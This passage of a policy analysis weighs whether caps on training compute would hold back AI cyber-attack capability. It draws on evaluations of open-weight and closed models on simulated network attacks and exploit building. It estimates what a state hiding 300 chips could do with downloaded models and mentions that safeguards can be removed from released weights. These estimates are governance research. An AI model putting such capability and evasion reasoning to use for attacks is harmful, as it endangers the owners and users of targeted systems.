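Long attacks on a single target need little chip time too. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. An open model with 40 billion active parameters could process that many tokens in about five and a half chip-hours. If such a model fails on Zero Energy, the cause is unlikely to be a shortage of chips to run it.

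Exploits for a well-defended browser take more compute. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before the fixes had reached users. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000. At the price AISI paid for GLM-5.2, the previous version, $1,000 buys about 2.2 billion tokens. If GLM-5.3 costs the same and has about 40 billion active parameters, each exploit took one chip about a week.

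### How far open-weight models trail on cyber tasks

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026) estimated that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the closed frontier. AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The easiest 18 tasks were for people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 were for specialists with ten or more years of experience. AISI then looked for closed models with similar success rates and compared release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February, at all four difficulty levels. AISI matched DeepSeek V4-Pro with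 Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, but in his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark interprets the same results as placing V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and the older GPT-5.

The gap was wider on long attacks. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro got less far than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier itself. The four-to-seven-month figure therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which was further behind on long attacks.

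AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adapt its software to them, but the small token budget on the short tasks may have made them look stronger than they are. AISI has also run few long attacks, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks security skill or because it loses track of a long plan. Above all, GLM-5.2 matched models from before the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, so AISI could not tell from this result how soon open models would repeat that jump.

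Moonshot AI released the open model Kimi K3 in July 2026. UK AISI tested it with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that does similar work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. Opus 4.6, which is five months older, had averaged 16, and the best US models now averaged 28.5. On a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for about 20. UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary and do not estimate its lag in months.

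Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Estimates of how far it trails closed models differ. The US government puts the lag at about four months, according to the Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. Some of the difference may arise because closed models improve in steps. If a tester judges an open model that scores slightly below Mythos Preview to be its equal, the lag is four months. Otherwise, the tester has to compare it with the models of February, and the lag grows to six months.

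In Anthropic's own comparison, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, according to The Straits Times. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), concludes that models like Mythos Preview now exist outside the companies that restrict them. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had predicted this, so it has some interest in the conclusion. GLM-5.3 looks weaker on multi-stage attacks. The security firm Irregular saw it complete 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

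eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model of about 700 billion parameters as GLM-5.2, and that Z.ai attributes all of the gains to more reinforcement learning and synthetic training environments. Z.ai has not published how much compute that training took. For GLM-5, an earlier model of about the same size, it reported 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens. If the later versions share that base, training it took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly as much as Qwen3 32B and a seventieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

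The best closed models have improved since these comparisons. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so nobody can yet say how many months an open-weight model would need to catch up on that range.

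## Would a cap on compute hold back cyber capability?

A cap on training compute would probably slow progress on the hardest tasks, such as breaking into a well-defended network, because only the newest frontier models can do them. It would do much less to limit bug finding and simpler attacks, since models that anyone can download already do both and need few chips to run. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because most of the evidence compares newer models with older ones, and these differ in much more than compute.

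### Thresholds, ceilings and chip limits

The mildest kind of limit is a reporting threshold, which gives developers extra duties but forbids nothing. The EU's AI Act has one at 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high impact capabilities", and it treats any general-purpose model with such capabilities as a systemic risk. Developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can move the threshold or classify a smaller model as a systemic risk. A US reporting rule set at 10²⁶ FLOP has been revoked.

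Under the European Commission's guidelines, regulators deciding whether a distilled model counts as general-purpose include the compute used for the original model (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The guidelines are more lenient about retraining someone else's model. A company normally takes on a developer's duties only if its retraining used more than a third of the original compute (Slaughter and May, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*). DeepSeek's step from V3 to R1 used about 5%.

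The most detailed proposal for a compute cap is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on AI far smarter than people until it can be done safely. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Further training of existing models could use at most 10²³. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps these figures. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes two other proposals, with caps of 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, that would let a joint international body train larger models.

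The same treaty would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, or with more memory than their combined 1,280 gigabytes, to sit in a declared facility open to inspectors. It would not limit the total number of chips a country holds, and declared facilities could still run existing models. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calculates that 16 H100s running at full speed would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the usual 30 to 50% of full speed, they would need four to nearly seven years.

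The table applies these limits to models from the earlier sections. Existing models would be exempt from MIRI's ceiling, so the MIRI column shows which ones nobody could train again. The last column assumes one byte of memory per parameter.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵ (EU) | Above 10²⁴ (MIRI) | Weights fit on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.7 × 10²³ | no | no | yes |
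| GPT-OSS-20b | 2–4 × 10²³ | no | no | yes |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | no | yes | yes |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 2–4 × 10²⁴ | no | yes | yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | no | yes | yes |
| GLM-5.3 | about 7 × 10²⁴, plus later training | probably not | yes | yes |
| Kimi K3 | about 10²⁵ or more | probably | yes | no |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | probably | yes | not published |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | yes | yes | not published |

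The training compute figure for Kimi K3 is a guess because Moonshot has not said how many tokens it used to train the model. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, so its training would cross 10²⁵ FLOP at about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot used 15.5 trillion for the previous model, Kimi K2.

A cap of 10²⁵ would therefore mainly restrict developers of closed frontier models and leave most open-weight developers free to continue. A cap of 10²⁴ would stop almost all developers, including the developer of Qwen3 8B, a model that fits on a single chip.

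### The case that caps fail

A cap on future training leaves every existing model in use. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and think it is infeasible to stop people from using the ones with public weights. The treaty they propose targets superintelligence, not hacking. They warn that if a model that could cause a catastrophe already existed, governments would have to control inference too, which is more invasive. No open model is known to be that dangerous, but open models already have some useful attack skills. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 took over a simulated company network and that Moonshot has since released its weights.

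Critics also argue that developers can replace training with inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews this literature. Pistillo and Villalobos, for example, list four ways to get frontier capability from a model below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute for inference. Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable. Ansari considers thresholds necessary but not sufficient.

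Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for the trade-off, counted in powers of ten:

effective compute = pre-training compute + 0.7 × extra inference

Four extra powers of ten of inference count as 2.8 powers of ten of training compute, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than was used to train Grok 4. Ord cautions that many ways of using extra inference reach a plateau, beyond which more inference doesn't help.

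Some models do plateau this way on long network attacks. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulation, GPT-4o stopped improving early as it used more tokens, while the newest models were still improving rapidly past a million tokens, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. An attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost AISI $1.19, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6. AISI could therefore run about 71 DeepSeek attempts for the price of one Opus attempt, but they would be of little use if they all stalled at the same step.

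Ord's rule should work better for bug hunting because each run is independent and a crash shows at once whether the run succeeded. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do* reports the same pattern in AISI's tests, where extra compute helped most when an agent could check its own work, for example by testing an exploit.

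Scaffolds could also keep improving under a cap, because Scher and colleagues' list of restricted methods leaves out anything that doesn't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, a combination of two open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1, matched Opus 4.7 on ten penetration-testing scenarios. The pair had twice the token budget of either model alone, so part of the gain came from extra inference, which a training cap would also allow.

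Further training of existing models is a bigger loophole in a compute cap than scaffolds are. Training Qwen3 32B on CTF-Dojo's transcripts took at most 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the amount that would need approval under MIRI's proposed treaty. Heavier reinforcement learning can exceed the limits. Turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1 took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than the treaty would allow for an existing model.

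GLM-5.3 is the strongest evidence for the critics, because it nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits after more reinforcement learning on what Z.ai says is an unchanged base model. A ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would have prevented this only if the reinforcement learning took more than about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly half the compute used to train the base model. MIRI's limit on further training might well have prevented it, but Z.ai hasn't published how much compute the reinforcement learning used. For cyber capability, the limit on further training may therefore matter more than the 10²⁵ ceiling.

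Models below MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP can still find some bugs. GPT-OSS-20b, for example, found 40 of the 95 flaws in AISLE's benchmark. But the typical cheap model found under a third of the flaws in C code, so this argument applies better to web applications than to operating systems.

### The case that caps help

Defenders of caps argue that nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. MIRI gives four reasons for limiting compute instead: it roughly tracks capability, developers can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can verify it by monitoring chips, and it tracks cost. MIRI concedes that better data or algorithms can produce a stronger model from less compute, and that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. Because of that uncertainty, it proposes a low cap.

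Supporters of a compute cap can cite considerable evidence from cyber evaluations. In AISI's tests, no model could complete expert-level security tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. Models also got much better at building exploits and carrying out long network attacks with each frontier release. Cheap models do worst on these tasks, so holding back the next generation should hold back the most damaging skills.

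This evidence is about model generations and only indirectly about compute. Developers haven't published compute figures for the models that made the jumps. A later version of Mythos Preview did better than the first on both of AISI's simulated networks, though it was probably no larger. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to solve Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. Some of these gains probably took a lot of extra training compute, which could count toward a cap, but others may have come from better methods.

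According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks cyber skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. If so, a cap on general training would restrain cyber skill even if nobody trained a model for hacking. But it would restrain cyber skill only as far as it restrained general progress, and algorithms improve too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer limited to 10²⁵ FLOP could match today's 5 × 10²⁶ in about three and a half years:

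3^3.6 ≈ 50

With a ceiling of 10²⁴, it would take a little under six years. MIRI thinks the recent trend is much faster, which would shorten both delays, so its treaty also restricts research on training methods. That is far more intrusive than counting chips.

Distillation provides a separate argument for caps, because if open-weight developers catch up by copying closed models, stopping the leaders also slows the followers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, a security company, suspect GLM-5.2 of being an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the claim is unproven. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has made a similar accusation against Moonshot. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's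 weak exploit results. Less or worse training could produce the same results, so they don't show whether K3 was distilled.

The training experiments support part of this argument, since CTF-Dojo's small models learned nothing from puzzles their teacher models couldn't solve. But reinforcement learning can work without a teacher, and exploits are easy to check, so a developer could keep improving a model's ability to write them without a stronger model to copy. A freeze would also leave today's closed models running, and rivals could keep copying them.

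Finally, a freeze would give defenders time. AISI describes the four-to-seven-month lag of open-weight models as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. A freeze would lengthen that window, and a fixed set of models would gradually run out of flaws to find in code that doesn't change. The curl project provides some evidence for this, since Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability there after earlier AI tools had prompted hundreds of fixes.

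Most software does change, however, and fixes reach users slowly. GLM-5.3 exploited that delay in Firefox. A freeze would help the owners of well-maintained software much more than a hospital running a server that nobody has updated in years.

### A state with 300 hidden chips

Suppose a state has signed a treaty that bans training above 10²⁵ FLOP but does not limit running existing models. It has downloaded Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's latest model. It has also hidden 300 H100s, which would have cost about $9 million at Scher and colleagues' 2025 price.

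At 30% utilisation, the chips perform about 7.7 × 10²¹ operations a day. Kimi K3's weights would fill 35 chips, so the state could run eight copies, each handling many conversations at once. The table shows how long various jobs would take.

| Job | Time on 300 H100s |
|---|---|
| All the model calls in DARPA's final, using DeepSeek R1 | 7 hours |
| 100 Firefox exploits like those GLM-5.3 built | 2 to 3 days |
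| 1,000 attempts at The Last Ones, using Kimi K3 | 3 days |
| Reinforcement learning on the scale that turned V3 into R1 | 20 days |
| Training a new model with 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.6 years |
| Training a new model on the scale of Grok 4 | about 180 years |

The state could search a lot of source code. It would get many false alarms, but it could pay people to check them. It could also turn newly published fixes into exploits within days, and the supply of suitable fixes would limit this work more than the supply of chips.

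The state could attack small, weakly defended networks in bulk. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, in 1 of 10 attempts, and the state could make about 370 attempts a day. With only 10 attempts, the true success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%, so the state might succeed once a day or more than a hundred times. Real networks would be harder to attack, because in the simulation the model starts with access and no one monitors the network. UK AISI and CAISI also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and a state with the weights could remove any safeguards that did.

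DeepSeek's model may be enough for some of this work. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, relaying a WIRED report, describes a test by the evaluation company Vals on two simulated corporate networks. DeepSeek achieved 73% of the objectives, and GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, an OpenAI model with restricted access, achieved 81%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, with DeepSeek achieving 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model 27. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

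There is no good evidence that the state could do the hardest tasks. On Irregular's FrontierCyber tests, which involve open-ended research on real targets, K3 made progress but produced no verified success. It also failed to gain full code execution on any of the 41 Chrome flaws, but its true success rate could still be as high as 7%, and a state with 300 chips can retry many times. Nobody has published a result for an open-weight model on Zero Energy.

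These tests measure models working alone, but a state would also have experts. Opus 4.6 could exploit the FreeBSD flaw only with human guidance, which an intelligence agency could supply. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much its strongest models would help a human attacker, and the published tests of K3 don't measure this either. The tests therefore probably underestimate what a state could do, by an unknown amount.

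Its models would also improve beyond today's level. The chips could do about 18 rounds of R1-scale reinforcement learning a year. The treaty wouldn't clearly forbid these rounds, and the state could hide them anyway. The harder part would be building good training tasks, which Z.ai credits for some of GLM-5.3's gains. But the state could not train a large new base model, because even one at the permitted ceiling would occupy all of its chips for years.

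In the short run, the treaty's cap would change almost nothing for the state, which has the same weights and chips either way. Without the cap, it could probably download models comparable to GPT-6 Astra within a year if open-weight developers kept up their recent pace. With a cap of 10²⁵, those developers might still reach that level, because most have stayed below the cap so far. The cap would slow them mainly if they depend on copying larger models, and the evidence for that is the weakest in the argument.

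MIRI's stricter treaty would outlaw the state's plan without making it impossible. A networked cluster of 300 chips would break the 16-chip limit. The treaty would allow 18 separate clusters of 16 chips and one of 12, as long as the state hadn't broken up a larger cluster to create them and didn't connect them or use them for prohibited training. The clusters could search source code independently, so they wouldn't need to be connected. Sixteen chips can't hold Kimi K3, even at half a byte per parameter, but they can hold GLM-5.3. MIRI doubts that inspectors could reliably detect clusters this small.

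### What a cap does to defenders

A cap also stops defenders from getting better models. Mediafax reproduces a summary of a study of 13 large US firms that had access to Mythos Preview, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic doesn't serve, but only about 40% more compared with 26 large firms from outside China. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, and the study counts only disclosed flaws, so the effect on security is uncertain. Still, if a cap had prevented Mythos Preview, these firms would have missed some of those flaws.

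If models stopped improving and only inference kept growing, attackers might benefit more than the people who respond to attacks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared AI agents on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, with agents investigating a recorded attack. Higher spending raised success on the puzzles but did not meaningfully improve the investigation, where agents often spent the extra money on more searches after missing a key clue. This is one defensive exercise, though, and more inference helps defenders find bugs as much as it helps attackers.

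Limits on chips favour defenders, because MIRI's treaty would let them run existing models at any scale in declared data centres, while a covert attacker would be limited to hidden machines. Defenders could also keep using today's best closed models, which are stronger than any the attacker could download. They would lose this second advantage if the weights of those models were leaked or released.

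### Restricting access and protecting weights

Anthropic and OpenAI already limit who can use their strongest cyber models, which keeps the models away from most attackers but doesn't stop anyone from training better ones. These limits are still useful, because the open-weight model Kimi K3 fails on exploits and long attacks. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* therefore goes too far when it argues that open-weight models are so useful for attacks that the limits are now pointless. But the closed models' advantage seems to last only months, and access limits can't restrict a model once its weights are public.

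Restrictions on use are also weak against governments. Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that the technology behind 15 was already in commercial use. None was adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards built into a model. Access limits work better against ordinary criminals and attackers who depend on a company's service, as the group that used Claude Code in 2025 did.

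Access limits and caps both depend on keeping the weights of closed models secure. Ord expects stolen weights to lose value as inference use grows, because the thief still has to pay to run the model. But for a government carrying out cyberattacks, that cost is small. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run against Zero Energy cost $168. A cap would make theft more attractive, since nobody could legally train a replacement. The covert state's 300 chips could hold a stolen model of up to about 24 trillion parameters, more than eight times the size of Kimi K3.
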